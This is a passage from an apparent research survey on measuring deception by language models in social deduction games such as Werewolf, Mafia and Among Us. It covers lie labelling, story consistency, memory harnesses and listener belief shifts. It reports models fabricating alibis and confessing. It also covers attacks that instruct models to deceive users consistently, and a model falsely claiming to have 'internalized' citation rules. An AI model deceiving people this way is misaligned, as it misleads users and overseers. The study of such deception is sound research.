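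### How the label changes the answer

Suppose Red makes five statements at the meeting. The table shows how each method would probably label them if Red is candid in private and the judge uses the same labels as in Milkowski and Weninger's study.

| Red's statement | Game log | Red's private answer | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in Medbay the whole time." | False | Deceptive | Falsification |
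| "Blue saw me in Medbay." | True | Deceptive | Concealment |
| "Yellow was in Storage." (Red has no idea) | Can't be checked | Deceptive | Falsification |
| "Someone was acting a bit odd earlier." | Can't be checked | Deceptive | Equivocation |
| "Let's all say where we were." | No claim | Honest | Equivocation |

According to the log, Red lied in one of five statements (20%), or in one of the two that could be checked (50%). Red admits to deception in four (80%). The judge finds deception in all five (100%), but falsification in only two (40%). Each percentage is accurate for the method that produced it. Published rates also vary widely. In Milkowski and Weninger's games, the rate is 2% if only falsification counts and 94% if all three kinds of deception count. *WOLF* reports a rate for Werewolves of 31% in its abstract and 76% in its results.

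### A combined procedure

The methods fail in different places, so a study can use each where it works best.

1. Separate the factual claims from questions, suggestions and opinions, and report how many there are of each.
2. Check every claim against what the speaker's prompt contained at the time. Keep a separate label for claims that the prompt neither supports nor contradicts, because that is where invented testimony ends up.
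3. Put factual questions to a copy of the speaker, such as "Where were you when Green died?" The copy's answers never enter the game, so they can't affect the play. A different answer in public is evidence of a lie rather than a mistake.
4. Give a model judge the statements that may mislead without being false. It needs the log, and its labels must include "truthful" and "can't tell". Have it label innocent players' statements too, since the deception it finds there gives a rough idea of how often it raises a false alarm.
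5. Have two people label about 100 statements from each of the judge's categories, including the rare ones, and publish the agreement for each category. With 100 statements, the margin of error is at most about 10 points.
6. Report each rate separately for deceivers and innocents, with its denominator.

For Red's five statements, this procedure should yield one lie, one misleading truth, one piece of invented testimony, one evasive remark and one harmless suggestion. Researchers can then count the invented testimony as a lie under Carson's definition, or leave it out under the traditional one, without relabeling the game.

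## Testing whether a lie holds together over many turns

Once researchers have labelled the lies in a game, they can ask whether the lies fit together. A false alibi always conflicts with the complete game log, since that is what makes it false. A test of coherence looks for conflicts that another player could discover, and there are four places to find them:

- the speaker's earlier statements
- the public record, which is whatever the game announces to everyone, such as deaths and votes
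- other players' testimony, as when Red claims to have been with Pink and Pink denies it
- the speaker's own moves and votes

When a player's claim conflicts with another player's testimony, one of them is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. An innocent player's claim can also conflict with testimony the killer made up. Researchers need the game log to decide whose claim was false. They also need to score the innocent players to see how many conflicts come from ordinary mistakes.

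*Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (Tanaka, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Werewolf contest for AI players that used two of these checks. The organisers used subjective ratings, rather than counts, to judge whether a player's statements contradicted one another and whether its votes and attacks fitted what it had said.

### Counting contradictions

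A count takes four steps.

1. Copy out each factual claim in the speaker's exact words. If a model judge does this, a program should confirm that the quotation appears in the transcript. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a study of models that deal with customers, counts a false claim only if the judge's quotation passes that test.
2. List the claims by meeting.
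3. Compare each claim with everything the players have said and seen up to that point, and compare announced votes with the votes that follow.
4. Report the share of claims that conflict with something, and where the first conflict appeared.

In the earlier example, Red kills Green in Electrical and is already in Medbay when Blue walks in. Red survives the first meeting, kills White, and has to speak again at the second. Red makes ten statements in the two meetings, and eight of them contain a factual claim or announce a vote.

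| Meeting | Red's claim | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I was in Medbay the whole time." | None |
| 1 | "Blue saw me in Medbay." | None |
| 1 | "I haven't seen Green since the start." | None |
| 2 | "Before the first meeting I walked from Storage to Medbay." | Red's first claim |
| 2 | "I voted for Pink last time." | Public record: Red voted for Yellow |
| 2 | "This time I was in the Cafeteria with Pink." | Testimony: Pink was there alone |
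| 2 | "I never saw White." | None |
| 2 | "I'm voting for Blue." | Red's vote: Red votes for Yellow |

Four of the eight claims conflict with something, and all four were made in the second meeting. Red's lies about Green and White pass every check because the only witnesses are dead. The conflict over Red's vote becomes apparent too late to affect that vote, but it could count against Red at the next meeting.

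A player can avoid contradictions by giving vague answers, so a count of contradictions needs a correction for vagueness. *PICon* (2026), a method for interrogating models that play an invented person, combines the share of answers that have real content with the share that contradict nothing.

score = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

In the version adapted to the game, Red has a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62. A player who makes one checkable claim in ten statements and never contradicts itself scores 0.18. Without this correction, the equivocating players in Milkowski and Weninger's games could look like perfectly consistent liars.

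Contradicting an earlier claim can also be good play. The contest's Werewolf games include a "possessed" player, a human who is secretly on the werewolf's side. In this role, Tanaka and colleagues' agent pretends to be the Seer on the first day. If it survives to the second day, when only three players remain, it reveals its real role so that it and the werewolf can vote together and win. A count of contradictions should separate these deliberate reversals from accidental contradictions. Before language models played these games, Eger and Martens (2018) studied this choice in *Keeping the Story Straight*, building agents for One Night Ultimate Werewolf that decide how long to stick to a story as other players reveal information.

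### Why length matters

If each statement has a 5% chance of contradicting the story, the chance that n statements contain no contradiction is 0.95ⁿ, or about 60% for 10 statements and 21% for 30. The killer in *Hoodwinked* made at most about 1.4 statements per game, so an error rate of this size would have been hard to detect.

The formula assumes the statements are independent, so that each carries the same risk whatever came before it. In real games, earlier statements probably raise the risk in some ways and lower it in others. Each new statement has to agree with all the earlier ones, so 10 statements form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 30 form 435. If each pair carries the same small risk, and a story still survives 10 statements 60% of the time, it survives 30 less than 1% of the time.

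Errors can also cluster in particular games. Suppose that in half the games the prompt contains a full record and the killer never slips, while in the other half the record is incomplete and the killer slips in 10% of statements. The average risk per statement is still 5%, but 52% of the stories now last 30 statements without a slip.

The safest approach is to measure survival in games that are actually long. Even then, killers voted out early never reach their thirtieth statement, so the killers left in late rounds are mostly the better or luckier liars.

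### What the model has to remember

A model can carry a secret from one turn to the next only if the prompt contains it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, where one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions about it. A model in the first role gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever settling on an object. If the other player gives up, it names some object that fits all its answers.

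Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) proved this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose the model is the host in Hangman and the board shows _ A _ E, which fits both CAKE and GAME. The other player guesses M. The right answer is yes for GAME and no for CAKE. But a model that sees only the public conversation receives the same text in both cases, so its answer has the same probabilities in both and can't be reliably right. The model could fix the word by writing it into the conversation, but then the word would no longer be secret. It may well choose a word in its private reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn.

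To test this, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and made copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model for its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, taken from five that all fitted the board. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had named and rejected the other four. Each figure below comes from 50 games of Hangman.

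| Model | Conversation only | Private notes, updated when the model chooses | Private notes, rewritten every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 50% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 72% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 78% | 100% |

A model that answered by tossing a coin would pass about 3% of the time, so without notes the smaller models did no better than chance. The notes were typically under 100 tokens. The harness made a large difference for Qwen3 32B, which passed 92% of the time when the program made it rewrite its notes every turn and 12% when rewriting them was optional. Four ready-made memory systems scored between 0% and 14% because they store what the players have said, which did not include the word.

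Notes don't always solve the problem. In a similar test, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness, Qwen3 32B passed only 18% of the time even with notes rewritten every turn. Using a larger model did not make up for a lack of notes. With those notes, though, the larger model in each family did better in both tests, which Baldelli and colleagues attribute to greater skill with tools.

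A killer in a deception game can stay consistent more easily than the host in Hangman, because the harness usually puts the killer's role and recent moves in the prompt, and an alibi becomes part of the public conversation as soon as the killer gives it. But if Red privately decides to blame Yellow at the next meeting and the harness discards that reasoning, Red loses the plan and has to start again.

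Lying also doesn't always require a fixed secret. A model that never chose a secret word can still answer every question without contradicting itself, and a wholly invented story only has to be consistent in the same way. A killer's story also has to avoid conflicts with real events that others may have seen.

*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark that includes the game twenty questions, tests only for public contradictions. The model loses if, for example, it says yes to a category whose members it has already ruled out, or denies the only word still possible. The program asking the questions sometimes asks again about a point that earlier answers have settled, to test whether the model will contradict itself. Players could question a killer in the same way, but only if the rules allow follow-up questions.

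Developers of game-playing agents have tried to help the model remember. Tanaka and colleagues have a model summarise each player's claims at the end of each day of the game, and put the summary in the next day's prompts. Their evidence that this keeps an agent consistent is a case study of a game the agents played against one another. Games in that contest last at most two days.

### Can a model repeat its own lie?

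Models can describe how to keep a story straight. *SocialGym* (2026), a study of models in several social games, includes advice that GPT-5-mini wrote for itself about Werewolf. It advised building up small, consistent details and reusing the same invented explanation in replies, votes and direct answers. The study attributes an improvement in play to the full set of notes, but the notes also cover detection, persuasion and timing, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model's lies became more consistent.

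Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, measured consistency directly. They told models to deceive the user consistently on 600 trivia, translation and arithmetic questions. When a model gave a false answer to a question it could normally get right, they gave it an unrelated task and then returned to the subject. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged whether the second answer was also false and whether it agreed with the first, and the researchers double-checked its labels.

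Up to 88% of GPT-4o's second lies agreed with its first, compared with 75% for o1 and 47% to 59% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. These percentages exclude cases where the model stopped lying. After a first lie, o1 lied again 91% of the time, so about 69% of its first lies were followed by a matching second lie. Gemini and Llama lied again only 7% to 8% of the time, so at most about 5% of their first lies were followed by a matching one. The consistency figures for Gemini and Llama are based on roughly 40 answers or fewer per condition, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

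Gemini and Llama therefore failed mainly by going back to the truth. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to combine recalling the instruction to deceive with building on their earlier answer. The models date from 2024 and had to keep up each lie for only one further question, with no witnesses to contradict them.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) tested whether models stand by a lie when asked follow-up questions such as "Are you sure about that?" A version of GPT-3 trained on one-turn conversations stood by its lies 47% of the time, and a version trained on two-turn conversations did so every time. Both were versions of GPT-3, so the difference probably comes from the training conversations and not from size. The researchers asked each of the 14 questions in a separate copy of the conversation, so the result doesn't show whether a model's answers would have agreed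 with one another.

### How impostors gave themselves away

Some lies fail because the liar admits the truth, rather than through a contradiction. In *Among Them*, Idziejczak, Korzavatykh and colleagues (2025) ran 640 text games based on *Among Us*, each with four crewmates and one impostor. In 31 games, the impostor admitted to being the impostor or to faking a task. Crewmates directly noticed the admission in only 8 of those games.

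In one of those games, an impostor named Dave had been starting the coffee maker in the cafeteria, which gave him an alibi. But his message opened with the words "As Dave the impostor" and a plan to sound helpful while reinforcing his alibi. Bob pointed this out at once. Erin and Alice confirmed they had seen Dave at the coffee maker but still called for a vote against him. Dave protested that he had only been discussing how he would respond, and the others voted him out.

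Dave's alibi agreed with the testimony of two witnesses and may even have been true, but private planning text in a public message gave him away. A harness with separate fields for planning and speech might have prevented the leak.

All eight models in the tournament used the same harness, but 23 of the 31 confessions came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the harness can't be the whole cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet confessed in 29% of its 80 games as the impostor, compared with 1.4% (8 of 560) for the other seven models. Vaugrante and colleagues saw much the same behaviour in their question-and-answer test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet either refused to deceive or announced the deception, in one case giving a false sum along with the correct one, so they excluded the model from their results. Its post-training may have made it reluctant to deceive, or inclined to explain what it was doing.

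Idziejczak and colleagues counted 31 confessions but didn't count contradictions, so their figure doesn't show how many stories failed. The crewmates didn't notice most of the confessions. Listeners who can miss "I am the impostor" can also miss a changed alibi, so studies that judge coherence by results should treat a killer's survival as poor evidence that the story held together.

### Longer games and longer tasks

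*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) tests models in a longer game built around memory. Three traitors and seven loyal players go through repeated rounds of killing, discussion and voting. Each player keeps structured notes on suspicions, alliances, strategies and past rounds, and the harness includes them in every prompt. This gives a traitor the record it needs to keep its story consistent. Curvo ran ten games with each of three models, and the same model played every role in a game.

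With GPT-4o, 93% of traitors survived to the end, or about 28 of 30. With GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, 33% did. The loyal GPT-4o players voted for a traitor only 10% of the time, although random voting in the first round would have picked one about 38% of the time. Something steered them away from the traitors, but GPT-4o played both sides, so the result doesn't show whether the traitors lied well or the loyal players were bad at detecting lies. The traitors also voted together in every game, which an attentive player could have spotted in the public record.

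Curvo reports ten measures of survival, voting and trust, but none compares a traitor's statements across rounds. All the games used the notes, so the results don't show how much memory helped either.

Outside games, *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models a series of 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up. Another model supervised the work, while unexpected events added pressure. An auditor model then looked for deception. It flagged 7.1% more cases when it could read the whole record up to that point than when it saw only the step after each event. Some of the extra cases were omissions or false statements that came several turns later. An auditor reading a longer record also has more to object to, so some of the extra cases could be false alarms.

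Xu and colleagues describe a "chain of deception", in which a model drifts from its instructions and ends up inventing information. In one case, the supervisor kept telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to cite its sources properly, and it kept citing them wrongly while claiming to have "internalized" the requirement. This conflict between what a model says and what it does is the kind that the check on moves and votes is meant to catch. But the study's main figures measure how often models deceive, not whether their lies are consistent. They range from 21% of interactions for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. *DecepEval* also includes long workflows with progress reports, but it too measures models' tendency to deceive.

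*Lies We Can See* has the fullest test of whether a model's words match its behaviour, using a three-dimensional version of *Among Us*. Other players can see an impostor walk, pretend to work, or run from a body, so its story has to fit what they saw. In the first experiment, Ahn and colleagues ran 192 games with two models and used a model as a judge to label the impostors' deceptive acts, which were divided into 23 kinds. The judge labelled 692 fabricated alibis, or 3.6 per game, and 24 cases where an impostor's vote didn't match what it had said in the chat.

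Twenty-four mismatches in 192 games seems low, but there is no figure from innocent players to compare it with. Impostors with more mismatches won slightly less often, but a correlation this small (−0.117) could be due to chance in 192 games. The number of fabricated alibis had almost no relation to winning (−0.017). Votes rarely decided these games anyway, and the crewmates won by voting out the impostors in only 7 of the 192.

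The harness also stored much of what impostors would otherwise have had to remember. When impostors had only their own first-person view, they killed nobody in ten games, so Ahn and colleagues gave every player a map with the others' last known positions. With the map, impostors didn't have to remember which players might have seen them. Impostors tended to do better with a plain record of recent steps than with notes on what each player was probably up to, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

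A second experiment covered 12 models, including several from 2026, in 1,152 games. The judge labelled the games of the three best and three worst impostors. The best three, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, pretended to do chores 12.6 times per game on average, compared with 1.9 for the worst three. Pretending in view of other players could support a later alibi, since those players could vouch for what they saw. But this comparison includes only six models, and in the first experiment impostors who faked more chores were no more likely to win.

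These are the most recent models in any of the game studies discussed here, but no one has measured whether their lies stay consistent from one meeting to the next. Ahn and colleagues count fabricated alibis but don't report whether an impostor's later alibis agree with its earlier ones, so three consistent alibis count the same as three contradictory ones.

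## Measuring whether the lie worked on the other players

Researchers often judge whether a deceiver's lies work on the other players by the win rate, the share of games the deceiver's side wins. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that the win rate gives little insight into the talk that led to the result. It also combines the effects of how well the deceiver lies, how well the accuser argues, how well the listeners judge, and how far the rules favour one side.

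### What the rules and luck contribute

The rules alone can give the Werewolves a high win rate. In the 100 Werewolf games that Agarwal and colleagues ran, the Werewolves won 70, the village won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. Five innocent players and two Werewolves remain after the first night if the Doctor never saves anyone. If the players then exile someone at random every day, the first exile hits a Werewolf two times in seven. When it does, the remaining Werewolf wins 8 games in 15. When it hits an innocent player, the two Werewolves win 13 games in 15.

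(2/7 × 8/15) + (5/7 × 13/15) ≈ 0.77

Werewolves who never persuade anyone would therefore win about 77% of these games, or 92% with seven players instead of eight. The actual Werewolves won 88% of the finished games, but less than 77% if unfinished games count as losses, so their record doesn't show whether their lies had any effect.

The suspicion scores from the same games should be a better guide, but they conflict. In the final table, Villagers suspect the Werewolves less (46%) than they suspect the Seer (54%), which would mean the Werewolves had fooled them. But the round-by-round average described earlier rises to 62% for Werewolves, higher than any role's figure in that table.

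Luck also affects who wins. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) reports win rates but doesn't treat them as the only criterion, because Werewolf results vary so much from game to game. Estimating the difference between two deceivers' win rates with a 5-point margin of error takes nearly 800 games per deceiver.

### Mini-Mafia: one liar, one accuser, one listener

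In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente simplified Mafia to measure the deceiver, the accuser and the listener separately. Their Mini-Mafia has one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. In every game, the mafioso kills a random villager during the night, and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then talk for two rounds, in random order and with at most 200 characters per message, before voting at the same time. The program breaks ties at random. The town wins if the mafioso loses the vote, and otherwise the mafioso wins.

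When the detective accuses the mafioso, the mafioso almost always accuses the detective in return, so the villager usually decides the vote. In one game, Bob, the detective, announces that Alice is the mafioso. Alice replies that she is the real detective and that her investigation showed Diana to be a villager. Diana knows that she is a villager, takes Alice's claim as proof that Alice is the detective, and votes Bob out. The lie is clever because the part Diana can check is true. Alice could work out Diana's role without an investigation, because she knew that she herself was the mafioso and Bob had just said he was the detective, which left only the villager.

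The formula for the mafioso's chance of winning, p, has three other quantities:

- m, the mafioso's skill at deceiving
- d, the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows
- v, the villager's sensitivity to the difference between the two

It works with the logit of p, which is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The logit is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. Costa and Vicente start from three axioms:

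1. The logit depends only on v and on the gap m − d.
2. If the gap is zero, the villager votes at random and p is 50%.
3. If v is zero, the villager also votes at random and p is 50%.

Call the gap x. For small values, any smooth function of v and x is close to a sum of simple terms:

logit(p) ≈ a + bv + cx + ev² + gvx + hx²

By the second axiom, this sum must be zero whenever x is zero, whatever v is, so a, b and e must all be zero. By the third, it must be zero whenever v is zero, whatever x is, so c and h must be zero as well. Only gvx survives. Choosing the unit of v so that g equals 1 gives the formula:

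logit(p) = v(m − d)

Adding the same number to every m and d leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every m and d while halving every v. Costa and Vicente therefore set the average m to 0 and the average v to 1. The scores are meaningful only for comparing the ten models in the study with one another.

The formula shows how much the listener matters. The table gives the mafioso's chance of winning for two gaps and three listeners.

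| Villager's sensitivity | Detective more skilled (m − d = −1) | Mafioso more skilled (m − d = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 50% | 50% |
| v = 1 | 27% | 73% |
| v = 2 | 12% | 88% |

In the middle column, the same liar faces the same accuser in every row, but wins 12% of games when the listener is sensitive and 50% when the listener guesses. A researcher who saw only the win rates might wrongly conclude that the 50% came from a far better liar. In the last column, the most sensitive villager is also the easiest to fool. The paper calls v "detection", but it measures how strongly a villager responds to whoever performs better, and that isn't always the player telling the truth.

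### What 14,000 games showed

Costa and Vicente ran 100 games for each of 140 combinations of models. Their published counts show that the mafioso's win rate depends heavily on the other players, which is a problem for using it to measure whether a lie worked. When Grok 3 Mini played both the mafioso and the villager, the mafioso won 3 games in 100 against Claude Opus 4.1 as detective and 72 in 100 against Llama 3.1 8B. Across the study, Llama never revealed its role in about 70% of its games as detective, so the mafioso often had no accusation to answer. The choice of villager also made a large difference. When GPT-5 Mini played both the mafioso and the detective, the mafioso won 2 games in 100 with Grok 3 Mini as villager and 36 in 100 with Llama.

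The next table shows each model's win rate over 500 games per role, calculated from the published counts. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points.

| Model | Wins as mafioso | Wins as villager | Wins as detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 54% | 71% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% | 63% |
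| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 58% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 59% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 58% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 56% | 23% |

The four best mafiosos are too close together to rank, but the other two roles have clearer extremes. Grok 3 Mini is the best villager, with an accuracy of 85.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 is the worst at 50.6%, no better than chance, although it does well in the other two roles. GPT-5 Mini has the highest fitted score as detective, and it announces its finding in the first round in 99.8% of games. The choice of detective affects the result more than the choice of mafioso, since changing the detective moves the win rate by up to 51 points and changing the mafioso moves it by up to 20.

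To test the formula, Costa and Vicente set aside a fifth of the combinations at a time, fitted the scores to the rest, and predicted the missing win rates. The mean squared error was 0.0073, so a typical prediction missed by about 8.5 percentage points. Chance alone would cause misses of about 4.5 points in batches of 100 games. The paper reports that the formula's error is 76.6% lower than the 0.0312 it lists for always guessing 50%. But by the published counts, always guessing 50% would give an error of about 0.052. The 0.0312 figure is roughly the error from always guessing the average win rate, so the formula seems to have beaten a harder baseline than the paper describes.

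The study tested only 140 of the 1,000 possible ways to assign ten models to three roles. All 140 had the same model in at least two roles, so nobody knows how well the formula predicts games with three different models. The formula also fits worst where it predicts that the mafioso will usually win. Its derivation drops all the higher-order terms, which matter most when the gap is large.

The scores also depend on the prompt. When Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with one of 12, the models' new deception scores correlated at only 0.5 with the old ones. The paper's text describes the rankings as dependent on the prompt, but one caption calls them "highly consistent" across these conditions, which is too generous for a correlation of 0.5.

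Speaking order had a clear effect. Mafiosos won 41.5% of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 35.4% overall, and detectives gained 7 points from speaking last. The mafiosos' 6-point advantage is larger than the gaps among the four best mafiosos, so in a study with a fixed speaking order, a model could appear to be a better liar because of when it spoke. Names had a smaller effect, with players called Bob winning 2.2 points more often than players called Diana. The paper also reports a mild advantage for male names, but that difference (0.4 points) is smaller than its standard error.

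Mini-Mafia still infers belief from the game's result, which can differ from what the villager believed. In one game, the villager said she was "leaning toward believing" the detective and then voted the detective out. In another, the mafioso answered the accusation by describing a dream about a red rose. The villager still voted against the detective, but the mafioso voted against the villager instead of the detective, which left a three-way tie, and a random draw eliminated the mafioso. The first game counts as a successful deception and the second as a failure, although the villager voted against the detective in both.

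### Asking listeners what they believe

In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara came closer to measuring belief by comparing games with and without talk and by separating witnesses' votes from non-witnesses' votes. Both comparisons still rely on votes, which don't show whether a listener was nearly certain or guessing. A researcher can instead ask the listener what it believes just before and just after a statement.

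Yang and colleagues measured how far a message shifts a listener's beliefs, using 1,224 messages from 200 seven-player games of Werewolf in which one player accuses another or voices a suspicion. They showed 40 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the game as a player on the village side had seen it. Each model first rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf), then read the message and reported how far each belief had moved. Every model read the same messages, so differences between the models can't come from the speakers, the rules or a lucky vote.

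A direct accusation by a villager raised suspicion of the accused by 0.98 on average. An accusation by a wolf raised it by 0.74 and also lowered suspicion of the wolf by 0.34. The model's prior trust in the accuser mattered more than whether the accuser was a wolf or a villager. When the model already trusted the accuser, a wolf's message moved suspicion of the accused by 0.96 and a villager's by 0.94. When it distrusted the accuser, a wolf's message moved suspicion by only 0.14.

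These measured shifts may be larger than the real ones. The model saw its own earlier rating when it reported the shift, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge could anchor its answer. Asking the model how far a message moved it also suggests that the message should have had an effect. Running the same procedure on a neutral message, such as "Let's hear from everyone", would show how much of the shift comes from the question. The study also covers only accusations, so it doesn't test whether a killer can use an alibi to lower suspicion of itself after another player has raised it.

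True statements should change beliefs too, so a change in a listener's beliefs isn't enough to show deception. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* compares beliefs with the players' real roles in two ways. The top-1 hit rate is how often a player's main suspect is a werewolf. Belief separability is the average suspicion of werewolves minus the average suspicion of everyone else. If separability falls after a werewolf speaks, the listener has become worse at telling werewolves from other players.

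Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, apply a similar idea to conversations such as a seller describing a house to a buyer. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the listener's distance from the truth at the end minus the distance at the start, divided by the number of statements the speaker made:

misalignment = (final distance from the truth − initial distance) ÷ number of statements

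Suppose a seller falsely says that a house has a garage, and the buyer's belief that it does rises from 0.5 to 0.9. That adds 0.4 to the distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth. If the seller also says truthfully that the house has a garden, and that belief rises from 0.5 to 1, the distance falls by 0.5. The total change is -0.1, even though the lie about the garage worked. A study that uses this measure should therefore also report the change for each fact.

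Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of these conversations were, and belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings. The next best measure, which counts any change in belief, towards the truth or away from it, had a correlation of 0.74, but 60 conversations are too few to show which measure is better. A separate model estimated the listener's beliefs from the conversation, so belief misalignment is only as accurate as those estimates.

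### When a model reads the transcript

A researcher can also give a finished transcript to an outside reader and ask who the deceivers were. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) used this method in *Hidden in Plain Text* to compare models with people. They ran 35 games of Mafia in which GPT-4o played all ten players, two of them mafiosos. They took 28 human games from an existing collection recorded with paid online participants. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to a given day, with the roles of eliminated players blacked out, and named two suspects. The table shows how often at least one of them was a mafioso.

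| Transcript up to | Games played by GPT-4o | Games played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% (11 of 35) | 46% (13 of 28) |
| Day 2 | 51% (18 of 35) | 57% (16 of 28) |
| Day 3 | 69% (22 of 32) | 74% (17 of 23) |
| Day 4 | 78% (7 of 9) | 63% (5 of 8) |
| All days | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

GPT-4-Turbo also named both mafiosos less often in the model games (8% against 13%). Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people in conversation, and that this holds whichever day the transcript stops. But in their own table, the detector did better on the model games on day 4, which contradicts the second claim. The overall difference of 6 points is also weak evidence. Its margin of error would be about 14 points even if all 198 readings were independent, and they aren't, because each game is counted up to four times.

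Even with a larger sample, it would be unclear what the detector was responding to. The average model game had about 29,500 words and the average human game about 430, so a single deceptive remark was much easier to miss in a model game. Kao and colleagues reply that the detector became more accurate as it read further into a game. But later days also bring more votes and deaths, which are useful clues in a transcript of any length, so the improvement doesn't show that a transcript about 70 times as long is equally easy to read.

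The detector had to tell mafiosos from bystanders, so its accuracy depends on how both groups wrote. All ten players in a model game were copies of GPT-4o and probably wrote similarly. If the innocent copies sounded as evasive as the guilty ones, the detector would struggle even when the mafiosos lied badly. People differ more from one another, and a nervous human mafioso may stand out for reasons unrelated to the quality of the lie. Being harder for the detector to spot is therefore a sign of blending in, which helps a deceiver but doesn't require a convincing lie. Kao and colleagues don't report whether the other players believed the mafiosos or how often the mafiosos won.

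Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, came to the opposite conclusion using a different game and different measures. In Secret Hitler, a secret minority of fascists tries to get its policies past a liberal majority that elects a new government each round. Bauer measured how well players identified roles, how deception decayed from round to round, and how each player affected the state of the game. Models playing fascists hurt their own side's position and often revealed hidden information by accident. The models' games were about 40% shorter than human ones, which Bauer attributes to their failure to sustain deception. Either side can win quickly, so short games alone don't show that deception failed, but the negative scores and the leaks support Bauer's reading. One of the models was Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, the same year as GPT-4o.

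### People at the table

None of these results shows whether a model can fool people. To test that, a few researchers have put models and people in the same game. Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, ran 21 games of Mafia with 64 people in total and one Llama 3.1 8B player in each game. The model decided when to speak and waited before posting, as if it were typing. In each role, it won about as often as people did. But if the program dealt the roles at random, the model would have been a mafioso in only five or six games, always on a team of two or three, so its win rate is very weak evidence of how well it deceives people.

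The players knew that one of them was a model, and 59.6% named the right one afterwards. Random guessing would have been right about 15% of the time, since each game had about eight players. Eckhaus and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as people struggling to detect the model. A simple classifier separated the model's messages from the human ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. A program can evidently pick up differences that many players miss, which is another reason not to treat GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts as a substitute for a human listener's. A player can also recognise the model without recognising the mafioso, or the reverse.

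*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) reports the largest of these experiments, which recruited 160 people for seven-player Werewolf. In each game, six people played with a plain language model, another person, or a language model with an extra component trained to choose among actions the model proposed. As a werewolf, the plain model won 54% of its games, the person won 66%, and the model with the extra component won 67%. Each figure comes from about 100 games, so the margin of error on the difference between any two is about 13 points, and the 12-point gap between the plain model and the person could be chance.

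Even if the trained player was better, its lies may not have been the reason. The plain model tended to attack Player 0 on the first night, which a Doctor could exploit by always protecting that player. Training made its choice of victim almost random. The human players also knew which player was the AI, so they may have treated its statements differently from a person's. When the AI was a werewolf, it had a human partner, whose lies counted towards the same win rate.

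In *Secret Robot* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, participants played Avalon, in which a secret Evil minority tries to get onto missions and sabotage them. The experiment randomly assigned games to three conditions with different numbers of AI players on the Evil team. Evil teams that included AI "grossly underperform" all-human ones, and the teams that paired a person with an AI player did worst. This suggests that the partners failed to coordinate, for instance by backing different stories, because if the models were simply bad liars, all-AI teams should have done worst. To separate poor coordination from poor lying, an experiment would have to ask the loyal players after each statement whom they suspected.

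## Comparing small and large models in the same game

A win rate is a flawed measure of lying, but it can show which of two deceivers does better in the few experiments that keep everything else in the game the same.

### What a fair comparison needs

The two models should come from the same family and have the same post-training. Both should face the same listeners, unlike the models in *The Traitors*, which played against copies of themselves.

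A fair comparison of small and large models also has to keep the rules the same. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight seats in Werewolf, with 500 games under each of four sets of rules. The werewolves won 27% of games under the standard rules and 43% after the researchers changed the speaking order, the handling of ties and the Doctor's powers. Because the same model played throughout, a gap of this size between two studies may come from the rules alone.

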